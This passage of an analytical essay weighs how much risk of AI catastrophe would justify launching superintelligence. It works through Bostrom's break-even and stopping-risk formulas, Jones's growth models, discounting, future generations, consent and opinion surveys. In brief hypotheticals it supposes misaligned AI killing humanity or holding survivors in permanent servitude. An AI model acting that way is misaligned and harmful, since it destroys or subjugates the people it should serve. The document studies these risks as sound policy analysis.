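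The treatments might also come late. Discussing systems just short of AGI, Bostrom points out that new medicines have to go through long clinical trials and then spread around the world. People would probably want trials after a launch too. If the treatments took ten years to arrive, the undiscounted break-even risk would barely change, but the discounted break-even risk would fall from 44% to 31%.

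Radical medical advances might come from ordinary research or narrower AI, without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments would be a reason to launch later. When readers raised this in online discussion of the paper, he replied that longevity research had been slow so far. He also thought that cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, faced formidable social obstacles. If other research raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 100, the break-even risk would fall only to 93% without discounting, but to 23% with discounting.

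Finally, the formula includes no outcome worse than death. Bostrom adds that misaligned AI might not kill everyone, so the tolerable probability of misalignment could be higher than 97%, plausibly even 100%. That follows only if the survivors have lives worth living. Several readers objected that they might not, for example if AI or the people who controlled it held them in permanent servitude. Including the chance of very long, very bad lives in the calculation would lower the break-even risk.

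### Growth against extinction

Bostrom's basic model leaves out money. The Stanford economist Charles Jones weighs economic growth against extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a working paper that *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024. In his model, a society can run a powerful AI for as many years as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. Jones says he made up the risk figure.

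To compare the two, Jones needs to value life in terms of consumption. American estimates put a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. A 1% risk of extinction is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, and the AI adds 10%, so it is worth running. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and a year of life is worth more dollars. Society should stop running the AI when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because the loss from the risk then also equals 10%. If the yearly risk were 2%, the loss would be 12% from the start, and society should never switch the AI on.

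The faster extra consumption loses value, the sooner society reaches the stopping point. Jones measures this with a parameter also called γ, but his applies to consumption and Bostrom's to years of life, so their values are not comparable. At γ = 1, known as log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and the value of a year of life rises with the natural logarithm of consumption. For that value to rise from six to ten, people have to become e⁴, or about 55, times richer. That takes 40 years, during which the risk of extinction adds up to 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. At γ = 2 they need to become only 57% richer, so society stops after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. At γ = 3 the total risk is 2%.

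The difference is so large because well-being has a ceiling when γ is above 1. At γ = 2, Jones's formula for well-being is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. Well-being is 6 today and could never exceed 7, so even infinite consumption would raise it by only a sixth. In later slides, Jones (2025) says that people need more years to enjoy what they have, not a fourth flat-screen television.

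Jones's second model is closer to Bostrom's. Society chooses once whether to launch AI or never launch it, and if it launches, it takes the whole extinction risk at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting.

| Value of γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
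|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At exactly γ = 1, society would accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics uses values above 1. That leaves longer lives as the only benefit in the table that could justify a large risk.

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk because their value doesn't run into the ceiling. An extra year is worth about as much as the years before it, and a death from cancer counts the same as a death from AI. In Jones's model, a future year loses 2% of its value for each year of distance, 1% because people may die first and 1% from discounting. Halving the death rate reduces this to 1.5%, so a constant stream of well-being is worth 1/0.015, or 67 years, instead of 1/0.02, or 50. That alone justifies a risk of 1 − 50/67,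 or 25%, and faster growth accounts for the rest of the acceptable risk. Putting Bostrom's 1,400-year lives into the same formula, with γ = 2 and 10% growth, gives about 50%. The two models' results are therefore closer than the headline figures of 97% and 2% suggest, and most of the remaining gap comes from discounting.

Jones also tried giving the future much more weight. If AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk at γ = 2 falls from 7% to 3%, because extinction now destroys more. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, though this is partly an artefact of his assumptions. Births continue at the same rate, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster for ever, and Jones counts every additional person as a gain. He also chose a discount rate that nearly cancels out in the world with AI, which makes the future there enormously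 valuable. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling lifespans justifies a risk of up to 50%.

An important gap in the first model is that nothing grows once the AI is off. Houlden's (2024) summary and extension of *The AI Dilemma* added ordinary growth of 2% a year. With γ close to 1, this cut the best period for running the AI from 37 years to 15 and the total risk from 31% to 14%, because people have less reason to gamble on AI if they will get richer anyway. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) instead criticizes such models for taking for granted that misaligned superintelligence would harm people.

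In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will be built and estimates how much it is worth spending to make it safer. US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that price, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person. Not all safety spending would work, but Jones finds that society should still spend at least 1% of GDP a year on it in most of the cases he considers, and almost 16% in his central case. Like Bostrom, he counts only the interests of people already alive. Launching an AI whose risk is below the break-even level can therefore still be a bad decision if the developer could have removed much of that risk at a price people would have been willing to pay.

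### Killing 97% of people

Bostrom notes in a footnote to his paper that the probability in the formula can also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch kills. One reader based an objection on this, using a hypothetical launch that would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. A person who didn't know which group they would be in could expect 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years, slightly more than the 40 they have now. Almost anyone would call this launch an atrocity, but under the formula it is slightly better than not launching and exactly as good as a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone.

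The reader then argued that the gamble is worse than killing 97% of humanity for certain, because the surviving 3%, about 240 million people, could have children and rebuild, while extinction would leave nobody to do so. On this argument, anyone who cares even a little about future generations should prefer the killing, and if the killing is unthinkable, the gamble should be too. Jones concedes a similar point about his own model, which treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the death of 10% of the population. He notes that many people would not treat the two alike, and that this could justify stricter limits.

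Bostrom replied in the discussion that the simple model was not meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. It shows only that launching raises life expectancy if the risk is below 97%, and his later models take more into account. He is right, and he also writes in the paper that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But the objection applies at any percentage. If launching at a 30% risk is the best choice under a more elaborate model, the equivalent atrocity is killing 30% of people.

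Bostrom also argued that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the results are the same. This has some merit. Most countries allow motor traffic, which is certain to kill some people every year, but none would execute the same number by lot. An equal number of deaths therefore doesn't prove that launching the AI is as wrong as killing by lottery. However, the distinction helps to defend a government that declines to stop AI developers more than the company that launches the system, because the company's own action would kill people. Bostrom added that a lottery gives people equal chances but very unequal outcomes, which some egalitarians object to, though the outcomes of a failed launch would be more equal only because everyone would die.

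None of these replies deals with the loss of future generations. On that issue, Bostrom said he would not defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth, and had worked out its implications because it may be part of a better view. The earlier *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) also found that the acceptable risk depends on whose interests count. Risks of a few per cent could be rational for humanity as a whole, while selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more.

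People alive today may care about more than their own lifespans. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom agrees that the prospects for life extension after a successful launch look excellent, but objects that Bostrom focuses narrowly on people's own well-being and does not discuss their consent. Haggstrom expects, without citing a survey, that the average person would not accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. If he is right, risk aversion about years of life is unlikely to explain the refusal, since γ would have to be about 0.997. People more likely refuse because they want their children to live and humanity to continue.

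Bostrom thinks that concern for others roughly cancels out, because young and old people care about each other. A wish for humanity to survive does not cancel out. A simple way to include it is to add the same bonus to both outcomes in which humanity survives, never launching and launching successfully. If people value humanity's survival as much as the rest of their own lives, the undiscounted break-even risk falls only from 97% to 94%. With 3% discounting, it falls from 44% to 28%, or to 7% if they value humanity's survival ten times as much as the rest of their own lives.

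## How much risk remains worth accepting when waiting makes AI safer

The break-even risk leaves out the option of launching later, perhaps with a safer system. Suppose a launch today has a 50% probability of catastrophe, and safety work cuts that probability by 20% a year. If people live 1,400 years after a successful launch, as Bostrom assumes, launching today gives an expected 700 years of life, compared with 40 without superintelligence. The risk is also well below the break-even level of 97%. But launching in two years gives 908 years, because the probability of catastrophe has fallen to 32% and only about 5% of people have died by then.

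| Launch after | Catastrophe probability at launch | Expected remaining years of life |
|---|---|---|
| No wait | 50% | 700 |
| 2 years | 32% | 908 |
| 5 years | 16% | 1,038 |
| 7.3 years | 9.8% | 1,059 |
| 10 years | 5.4% | 1,041 |
| 20 years | 0.6% | 860 |
| Never | none | 40 |

The best launch date is about 7.3 years away, though any launch between five and ten years from now comes within 2% of the best result. After 20 years the launch is almost safe, but 39% of the people alive today have died by then.

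### Deriving the stopping risk

The 9.8% in the table is the stopping risk. As before, m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 0.025 and about 0.0007. The catastrophe probability *p* shrinks at a continuous rate *r*. A fall of 20% a year corresponds to *r* = −ln(0.8), or 0.223. Life expectancy with a launch at time *t* is

(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − *p*)/m₁

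The first part is the number of years people live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1/m₁ years that follow.

If the launch slips by a year, a share m₀ of people die first, and each of them loses a 1 − *p* chance of 1/m₁ years. In return, the catastrophe probability falls by about *rp*, and people live through the extra year. The costs and gains are equal when

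m₀(1 − *p*)/m₁ = *rp*/m₁ + 1

Multiplying by m₁ and solving for *p* gives the stopping risk:

*p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + *r*)

In the example, this threshold is 0.0243/0.248, or 9.8%. At the start, a year of safety work lowers the risk by 10 percentage points. Ordinary deaths during that year are a loss equivalent to only 1.25 points, because 2.5% of people die and half of them would have died in the launch anyway. Once the risk has fallen to 9.8%, the gain and the loss are both about 2 points a year.

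The starting risk does not appear in the formula and affects only the length of the wait, which is ln(p₀/*p*)/*r* years for a starting risk of p₀. The wait is 9.4 years from 80% and 3.2 years from 20%, but both end with a launch at 9.8%. A system that starts at 5% is already below the stopping risk, so waiting would do more harm than good. Experts who disagree about how dangerous a launch would be today could therefore agree on the stopping risk, provided they agree on how fast safety is improving.

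If safety work achieves nothing, *r* is zero and the formula gives the break-even risk, 1 − m₁/m₀, or 97%. The break-even risk is therefore the right limit only when waiting doesn't make the launch safer.

Some assumptions that largely determine the break-even risk have little effect on the stopping risk here. Discounting future years at 3%, which more than halves the break-even risk, lowers the stopping risk only from 9.8% to 8.7%. Without discounting, even an infinitely good life after success would raise the stopping risk only to 10.1%, because once that life is good enough, only the chance of living to see it matters. Bostrom notes that discounting can also raise the stopping risk. If life after success is twice as good, 3% discounting raises it from 9.9% to 14%, because impatient people dislike postponing the better life.

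The death rate matters much more. At the actual rate of about 0.75% a year, instead of Bostrom's 2.5%, the stopping risk is about 3%, and the wait from a starting risk of 50% is nearly 13 years. The true stopping risk is slightly higher because the people now alive will be older by then, but it is still well below the 9.8% that Bostrom's rate gives.

### The speed of safety progress

The table shows how the stopping risk and the wait depend on the speed of safety progress, for a starting risk of 50%.

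| Yearly fall in risk | Stopping risk | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 20% | 9.8% | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

Bostrom observes that an early launch is best when safety progress is either very slow or very fast. When progress is slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the additional deaths from ordinary causes, even if the risk is high. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by less than about 2.3% a year, the best choice is to launch immediately. When progress is fast, the developer should wait until the risk is low, but it reaches that level quickly. The longest wait, about 9.6 years, comes when the risk falls by about 7.5% a year.

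If a regulator used the stopping risk as a limit, a company could get a looser limit by neglecting safety research. If its safety progress slowed from 20% to 5% a year, for example, its stopping risk would rise from 9.8% to 32%. The regulator would have to base the limit on the progress that a serious effort could achieve, regardless of the company's actual progress.

But more effort on safety may not produce proportionally more progress. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power between serving customers, building more capable models and doing safety research. In its main scenario, raising safety research's share from 5% to 100% makes safety knowledge grow only 2.7 times as fast. That figure is an assumption about diminishing returns, and nobody knows whether it is right.

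### When future generations count

The harm from waiting considered so far is the deaths of people now alive. On the impersonal view, a much larger loss is at stake, which at first seems to favour haste. Bostrom (2003) estimates in *Astronomical Waste* that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives.

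Bostrom nevertheless concludes that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent would last years or decades. A ten-year delay would lose a hundred-millionth of a billion-year future, whereas cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save a hundredth of it. Bostrom estimates that such a cut is worth more than 10 million years of delay. The argument works only if the lives of people who may never exist count fully and their value does not shrink much with distance in time. Many people reject these assumptions.

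Haggstrom finds it very uncharacteristic of Bostrom to focus on people alive today, given this earlier work. But *Astronomical Waste* already argued that someone who cares only about existing people has to balance the risk of catastrophe against the risk that those people die of old age first. Bostrom also planned an impersonal analysis for the 2026 paper, but left it for future work that he admits "might never get done".

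If waiting had no cost at all, it would be worth waiting for as long as the risk kept falling. Binder's 2021 model supplies the missing cost, which is that humanity may go extinct from some other cause before the launch. The only aim in the model is to maximise the chance that humanity reaches a safe future. A successful launch secures that future and a failed one causes extinction. With a background extinction risk of *b* a year, the chance of success is

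e^(−*bt*) × (1 − *p*)

Waiting another year raises the chance of a successful launch by about *rp*, but loses a share *b* of the existing 1 − *p* chance of success. The gain equals the loss when *rp* = *b*(1 − *p*), so waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk *p* falls to *b*/(*b* + *r*).

A common choice for *b* is 0.1% a year. *Existential Risk and Growth*, by the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), also uses it, citing Nicholas Stern. Assuming the same safety progress as before, the two views compare as follows.

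| | Person-affecting view | Impersonal view |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of waiting | 2.5% of people die | 0.1% chance of extinction |
| Stopping risk | 9.8% | 0.45% |
| Wait from a 50% risk | 7.3 years | 21 years |

The two formulas are almost the same, and nearly all of the gap between their stopping risks is due to the yearly loss from waiting, which is 25 times smaller on the impersonal view. The size of the future does not appear in Binder's formula and matters only because it makes ordinary deaths negligible by comparison. The two stopping risks would be equal if the background risk of extinction were about 2.4% a year.

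Launching at the later date instead of the earlier one would raise humanity's chance of survival from about 90% to 97%, but roughly 860 million people would die of ordinary causes during the extra 14 years, at today's rate. Seven or eight percentage points of today's population is only about 600 million people, so the delay is a bad choice for someone who counts only the living, though clearly worth it for someone who also counts future generations. Better evidence about AI could change all of these numbers, but it would not settle whether to count future generations.

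The answer on the impersonal view also depends on the background risk, which nobody knows well. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the risk of extinction from natural causes is less than 1 in 870,000 a year. If natural causes were the only other danger, the stopping risk would be about 1 in 190,000 and the wait about 51 years. At the other extreme, if safety work achieves nothing in Binder's model, any launch with some chance of success is better than waiting for ever, because a constant background risk eventually kills everyone.

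### The argument that faster progress is safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that people who care about humanity's long-term survival should usually want technology to advance faster, which seems to be a case against waiting at all.

Suppose that each level of technology carries its own yearly chance of catastrophe. The total danger at a given level is roughly that chance multiplied by the years spent there, so humanity halves the danger by passing through twice as fast. Faster progress brings humanity to safety sooner if advanced technology eventually becomes safe, and if it never does, catastrophe comes eventually at any speed. Stopping at a level with a constant yearly risk also makes catastrophe certain in the long run. One paper gives the example of a world reset to 1924, which might be safer for a while but would have to go through the nuclear standoffs again.

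They also give an economic reason to expect the danger to fall, which is that people give up more consumption for safety as they get richer, as in Jones's models. Risk rises at first and later declines, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve". The decline is fast enough for long-term survival to be possible only if Jones's γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value, is above 1. In their illustration, humanity has a 65% chance of never suffering a man-made existential catastrophe, and jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

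Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result depends on all technologies speeding up together. In their counterexample, dangerous technology accelerates while safety measures improve at the same pace as before, which makes an avoidable catastrophe certain. A developer who delays a launch while safety research continues slows the dangerous technology but not the safety research, so the main result doesn't count against the delay.

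It also matters whether the danger comes from having a technology or from introducing it. If each new technology is a separate experiment with a fixed risk, the speed of progress doesn't change the total risk. Faster progress can increase it if running several experiments at once is more dangerous than running them in turn. The danger from a superintelligence comes mainly from launching it. In the 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. This rate is positive as long as existing technology poses any risk, according to a passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026).

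Finally, the economic part of the argument assumes that governments respond well to danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse its conclusion, and they say their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technologies.

Under these conditions, the argument is much stronger against a permanent ban or a general slowdown than against delaying one dangerous launch. If ten years of progress in every field are worth 0.7 percentage points of survival, a delay that cut the probability of AI catastrophe from 10% to 9% would be worth more than those ten years. But the argument still applies to a slowdown that brings no extra safety. In Gan's model, each step to a stronger model is just as dangerous when development slows down, and the slowdown adds months of danger from the models already in use.

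### Steady progress, a known starting risk and one decision-maker

Bostrom's simple timing model and Binder's worked example both assume that safety work cuts the risk by the same proportion every year. Gan points out that nobody has measured that proportion. Gan's scenario relies on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and implies that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger. That is about 64% a year, far more than the 20% in the worked example. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) gives estimates from about 51% to 75% a year, depending on the assumed benefit of a pause. At the low end, Bostrom's formula gives a stopping risk of 3.3%, reached after 3.8 years from a starting risk of 50%. At the high end, it gives 1.7%, reached after 2.4 years. These figures depend on a guess about how much a pause would help, so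 they are not evidence that it would.

The impersonal view depends more on steady progress. Reducing the risk from 50% to 9.8% is about a fivefold cut, while reducing it to 0.45% takes a 112-fold cut over two decades. If no amount of research can remove the last 2 percentage points, the best launch date in Binder's model is still about 21 years away, but the risk at launch is 2.4%. A rule requiring 0.45% would then become a permanent ban that nobody had chosen. A regulator would therefore need to check whether the risk was still falling before holding developers to a limit worked out years earlier. Bostrom's more elaborate models let the pace of safety work vary and add safety tests.

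The starting risk is just as hard to establish. The estimates Gan cites range from 5 to 10% in surveys of AI researchers, to 25% from the group Samotsvety Forecasting, to 75% from the AI Futures Project. They do not all refer to the same event or period, so the comparison is rough. If risk falls 20% a year, the person-affecting wait is zero for a starting risk of 5%, about four years for 25% and about nine years for 75%. The impersonal wait varies proportionally less, from 11 to 23 years.

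Someone who thinks initial risks of 5% and 75% are equally likely could use the average, 40%, and launch after 6.3 years, when the average has fallen to 9.8%. But the actual risk would then be either 1.2% or 18%. The launch would be too early if the risk were 18%, and years too late for people who died waiting if it were 1.2%.

The assumption of a single decision-maker is the least realistic. Bostrom acknowledges that nobody fully controls the timing. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that once the market is large enough, firms race to build AGI even though achieving it has negative expected value. Binder notes a similar problem with governments that care mainly about their own survival. A government facing a 1% yearly risk of destruction in war would have a stopping risk of 4.3%, almost ten times the figure for humanity as a whole.

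Competition can shorten the wait even for a developer who cares only about the common good. If the rival is equally careful, the threat of being overtaken is no reason to hurry, because the rival's launch next year would be safer than the developer's own launch today. But suppose there is a 20% chance each year that a reckless rival launches first, with a catastrophe probability that stays at 50%. The developer's stopping risk then rises from 0.45% to about 25% on the impersonal view, and from 9.8% to about 29% on the person-affecting view. The waits shrink to about three years and two and a half years respectively, so the choice between the two moral views makes little difference to when the developer should launch.

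## Consent and the right to set the limit

Bostrom models humanity as a single patient who weighs its own gains and losses, like a heart patient choosing an operation. In practice, a few executives and officials would decide whether to launch advanced AI, and about eight billion other people would bear a risk that almost none of them have chosen. Even if the launch were a good bet for every one of them, it could still be wrong if nobody had the right to make that bet on their behalf.

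The argument from consent has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Imposing a serious risk of death on people requires their consent, or a fair procedure that decides on their behalf.
2. The people whom advanced AI puts at risk have not consented, and no fair procedure has decided for them.
3. So a favourable expected value is not enough to justify a launch.

### Jumping the bridge

The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi ride with two close relatives. A drawbridge ahead has begun to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, whose company was about to release GPT-5.

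Häggström points out three differences between the cases. The passengers know the odds of the jump, while nobody has reliable odds for a new AI model. Far more is at stake with AI, in benefits as well as lives. And the driver asks permission, while Altman had asked few or none of the people GPT-5 might endanger. Häggström thinks these differences give Altman even more reason for restraint than the driver. The unknown odds and the missing permission do, but it is less clear that the higher stakes do. A launch that might cure ageing offers far more than five minutes, so the taxi is a better comparison for an ordinary product release than for superintelligence.

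The jump is also such a bad bet that the passengers should refuse it even if consent didn't matter. Suppose instead that a successful jump would give each of them 20 extra years of life. It would then be an excellent bet, since someone with 40 years left could expect 0.99 × 60, or 59.4 years. Most people would probably still think that the driver had to ask before accelerating. If so, the duty to ask does not depend on the jump being a bad bet.

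The duty depends on the size of the risk. Häggström would not object to a manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of killing someone, and every driver puts pedestrians at some small risk without asking them. Someone therefore has to decide what counts as a "serious" risk. HSE's upper limit of 1 in 10,000 a year is a reasonable candidate, and most estimates of AI risk are well above it.

It is hard to argue that the public has already consented to a risk of extinction from AI. People don't agree to that risk by using a chatbot, and giving it up doesn't protect them. Almost a quarter of people in Britain have stopped using AI or cut back because of recent warnings, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*, but an AI catastrophe would kill them along with everyone else.

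Consent to one launch would not cover the next. Häggström notes that accepting a 2% risk for GPT-5 would mean accepting it again for each successor and each rival's model, but people who said they could accept 2% would presumably mean 2% in total.

### Vetoes, everyday risks and deaths from delay

Informed consent in medicine gives each patient a veto. Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson on why this is hard to extend to large projects. No project that affects many people could go ahead if each of them had a veto, and Hansson thinks it is wrong to call the arrangement informed consent if people cannot opt out. Häggström accepts that the medical rule doesn't fit and asks instead for collective, democratic consent, given through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand. He adds that even a successful AI launch would disrupt every part of the labour market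 and transform society, so the public should have a say in that too.

The impossibility of unanimous consent is therefore a good objection to giving everyone a veto, but not to requiring a fair procedure.

Governments also impose risks by building roads, licensing power stations and routing aircraft over cities. A common justification in the ethics of risk is that people exchange these risks. Drivers endanger one another, and each benefits from being allowed to drive. The exchange is fair if the risks are small and the people who bear them share in the benefits and can change the rules through politics. A launch of superintelligence might spread its benefits widely, but the risk would be large and most of the people bearing it could not vote in the country where the developer is based.

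Nuclear deterrence is a closer precedent than roads. For decades a few governments have exposed the whole world, including neutral countries, to a risk of nuclear war without asking anyone. This shows only that governments do impose such risks, and many people think they were wrong to do so.

A more difficult objection is that people who might have lived if a launch had come sooner never consented to the delay. If every decision that led to deaths required the consent of those who would die, both launching and waiting would be forbidden. Defenders of consent can reply that killing people is worse than letting them die, which counts against a company that launches a lethal system. This reply is weaker as a defense of a launch ban, because the government would be actively blocking a possible rescue, much like a regulator that keeps a promising drug from dying patients. However, an experimental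 drug endangers only the patients who take it, and their right to risk their own lives does not extend to risking everyone else's.

The argument from consent is stronger on who should decide than on what they should decide. It counts heavily against a company that launches an advanced AI system on its own authority. But a government that imposed a long ban would also owe an explanation to the people who would die during it, and would need a fair procedure for the ban as much as for a launch.

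### The old, the ill and the young

Bostrom acknowledges that no single launch date is best for everyone. People who are old or ill may die before a late launch, while the young have time to wait for a safer system. The table uses his simple timing model to compare an older person with 8 years left to live and a child with 75, again assuming that the catastrophe probability starts at 50% and falls by 20% a year.

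| Launch after | Catastrophe probability | Older person's chance of surviving until and through the launch | Child's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 36% | 53% | 63% |
| 7.3 years | 9.8% | 36% | 82% |
| 10 years | 5.4% | 27% | 83% |

The earliest date is best for the older person and the latest is best for the child. If the launch moves from year 1.5 to year 7.3, the older person loses 17 percentage points and the child gains 19. Waiting until year ten loses the older person another 9 points and gains the child only 1. The child benefits more from waiting than the table shows, because the model gives everyone a constant death rate and few children die within ten years. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that Bostrom assumes after a successful launch, and so loses almost nothing by waiting while the risk falls.

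Suppose one passenger in the taxi is having a heart attack and will die unless the car crosses the bridge now. The others should probably accept a tiny risk to save that passenger, but few people would say they must accept a 36% chance of dying. The old and ill likewise have a claim on everyone else that justifies some extra risk, but much less than they would choose for themselves.

Bostrom expects poor people to favour an early launch as well, since they have less to lose and more to gain. He argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average, even though their populations are younger, because life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years lower than in the richest countries.

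This argument depends on the benefits reaching the poor. At a 3% discount rate, the stopping risk for someone with 40 years left is 8.7% if they are sure to receive the new treatments, but only 1.4% if they have a one-in-ten chance of receiving them. Without discounting, it falls only from 9.8% to 7.8%. Poor people who discount the future and expect the rich to take most of the gains should therefore want a much safer system before anyone launches it.

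Many ethical theories give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, a view known as prioritarianism. Bostrom thinks it generally favours an earlier launch, because the old, the ill and the poor are worse off and gain from speed. But this depends on whether the worst off are those with the fewest years left, which gives the old priority and favours an earlier launch, or those who have lived the fewest years so far, which gives the young priority. Bostrom rejects the second measure with an example of two people, aged 10 and 20, who will both die at 30 without a treatment that would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong that the 10-year-old should have a stronger claim just for having lived less.

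He prefers to count total expected lifespan. In rich countries, people of about 80 have the lowest total, because the young can expect decades of medical progress. This measure therefore also favours a somewhat earlier launch. In poor countries, high infant mortality makes the result unclear.

The measure most favourable to delay is Bostrom's "full cup", which treats a life as complete at about 70 and further years as adding little. On this measure, the old would gain little from a launch while the young could lose most of a full life, so the best launch date would be significantly later. Bostrom replies that extra years in old age seem less valuable now mainly because of illness and loneliness, which a successful launch could remove. He also cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent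 health.

That is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't settle who should have priority. An 80-year-old who dies during a delay has already had the decades that a 20-year-old would lose in a failed launch. Some medical ethicists would give the 20-year-old priority for this reason, even if both value their next year equally. Giving priority to the worst off therefore supports speed much less than Bostrom suggests.

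People's stated preferences don't follow their narrow interests very closely. Older Australians are more sceptical of AI than younger ones, according to Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025), although they would have the most to gain from an early launch. In a 2023 YouGov poll of Americans, however, 62% of adults under 30 but only 29% of those 65 and over were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race from any cause. Bostrom warns that stated preferences may reflect different beliefs about AI, or love for grandchildren, as well as self-interest. A government therefore can't assume that old people would consent to a large risk just because a model implies that they should.

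### What risk people say they would accept

Very few surveys ask how much AI risk people would accept. The closest is a 2025 survey of 933 Australians, 94% of whom expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026). The university puts the risk of death in aviation at 1 in 30 million per flight, or about 150 deaths a year, and says expert assessments of AI risk are at least 4,000 times higher. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, likens that level of AI risk to five Dreamliners crashing every day.

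Five full Dreamliners crashing every day would kill about 600,000 people a year, which is indeed 4,000 times 150. If the aviation standard is treated as a limit on extinction risk, an average of 150 deaths a year among eight billion people corresponds to a 1 in 53 million annual chance of extinction, only about twice Russell's limit. But this conversion goes well beyond the survey. People who expect AI to be as safe as flying may have everyday products in mind, and they may care more about one disaster that kills everyone than about the same average number of deaths spread over many years.

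There seems to be no comparable survey of experts, only individual statements. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would not halt AI development if the resulting probability of extinction were below 2%, a personal limit that Aaronson calls his "Faust parameter". Aaronson's reason is that AI might save humanity from other dangers. Even spread over a century, a 2% risk is about 20,000 times Russell's limit. Häggström declines to name his own limit but thinks current risks, which he puts above 10%, are far too high.

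Surveys of how likely people think catastrophe is are much more common:

- In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave the probability of future AI advances "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.
- In October 2025, 25% of 3,543 Australians told Roy Morgan that AI presents a risk of human extinction within 20 years.
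- In May and June 2026, 27% of 3,008 registered American voters thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, as Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports.
- In September 2026, 17% of 2,064 American adults said that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

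None of these figures is a limit on acceptable risk. Someone who puts the probability at 1% may find it intolerable, while someone else may put it at 20% and want to go ahead for the sake of the cures. Of the voters who told Jain's pollsters that extinction was likely, almost none named AI as one of their top two issues. They may accept the risk, doubt that politicians can do anything about it, or not have thought much about their answer.

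Poll questions about policy come a little closer to measuring whether people accept the risk. In the September poll that The Blaze reported, 48% of Americans wanted a pause to reduce the risks and 31% wanted development to continue. In Britain, 37% wanted to pause the most powerful systems until stronger safeguards were in place, and another 18% wanted to stop development altogether, according to LBC. The 37% endorsed a conditional pause, but the question didn't specify the level of risk at which it should end. A more useful survey would measure the highest probability of a specific harm that people would accept over a stated period, given the expected benefits.

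### Who should set the limit

As Koessler and colleagues observe, AI companies now decide implicitly how much risk is acceptable whenever they train or release a model. The companies know most about what their models can do. But they keep much of the profit while everyone shares the risk, and Koessler and colleagues warn that a company has a strong incentive to call a risk acceptable once it has seen the estimate. Putting cautious people in charge solves only part of this problem. In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee. Axios reports that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if developers build it without more robust alignment. A director with that view may well press for a strict limit, but the people at risk did not choose OpenAI's directors and cannot remove them.

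Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to define risk limits, though they argue for this only briefly. Their main reason is that a risk limit concerns harm to society, not to the company. A regulator doesn't profit from a launch, can consult the public, and can check a company's estimates against its own. Governments also have intelligence that companies lack about malicious actors and society's weak points.

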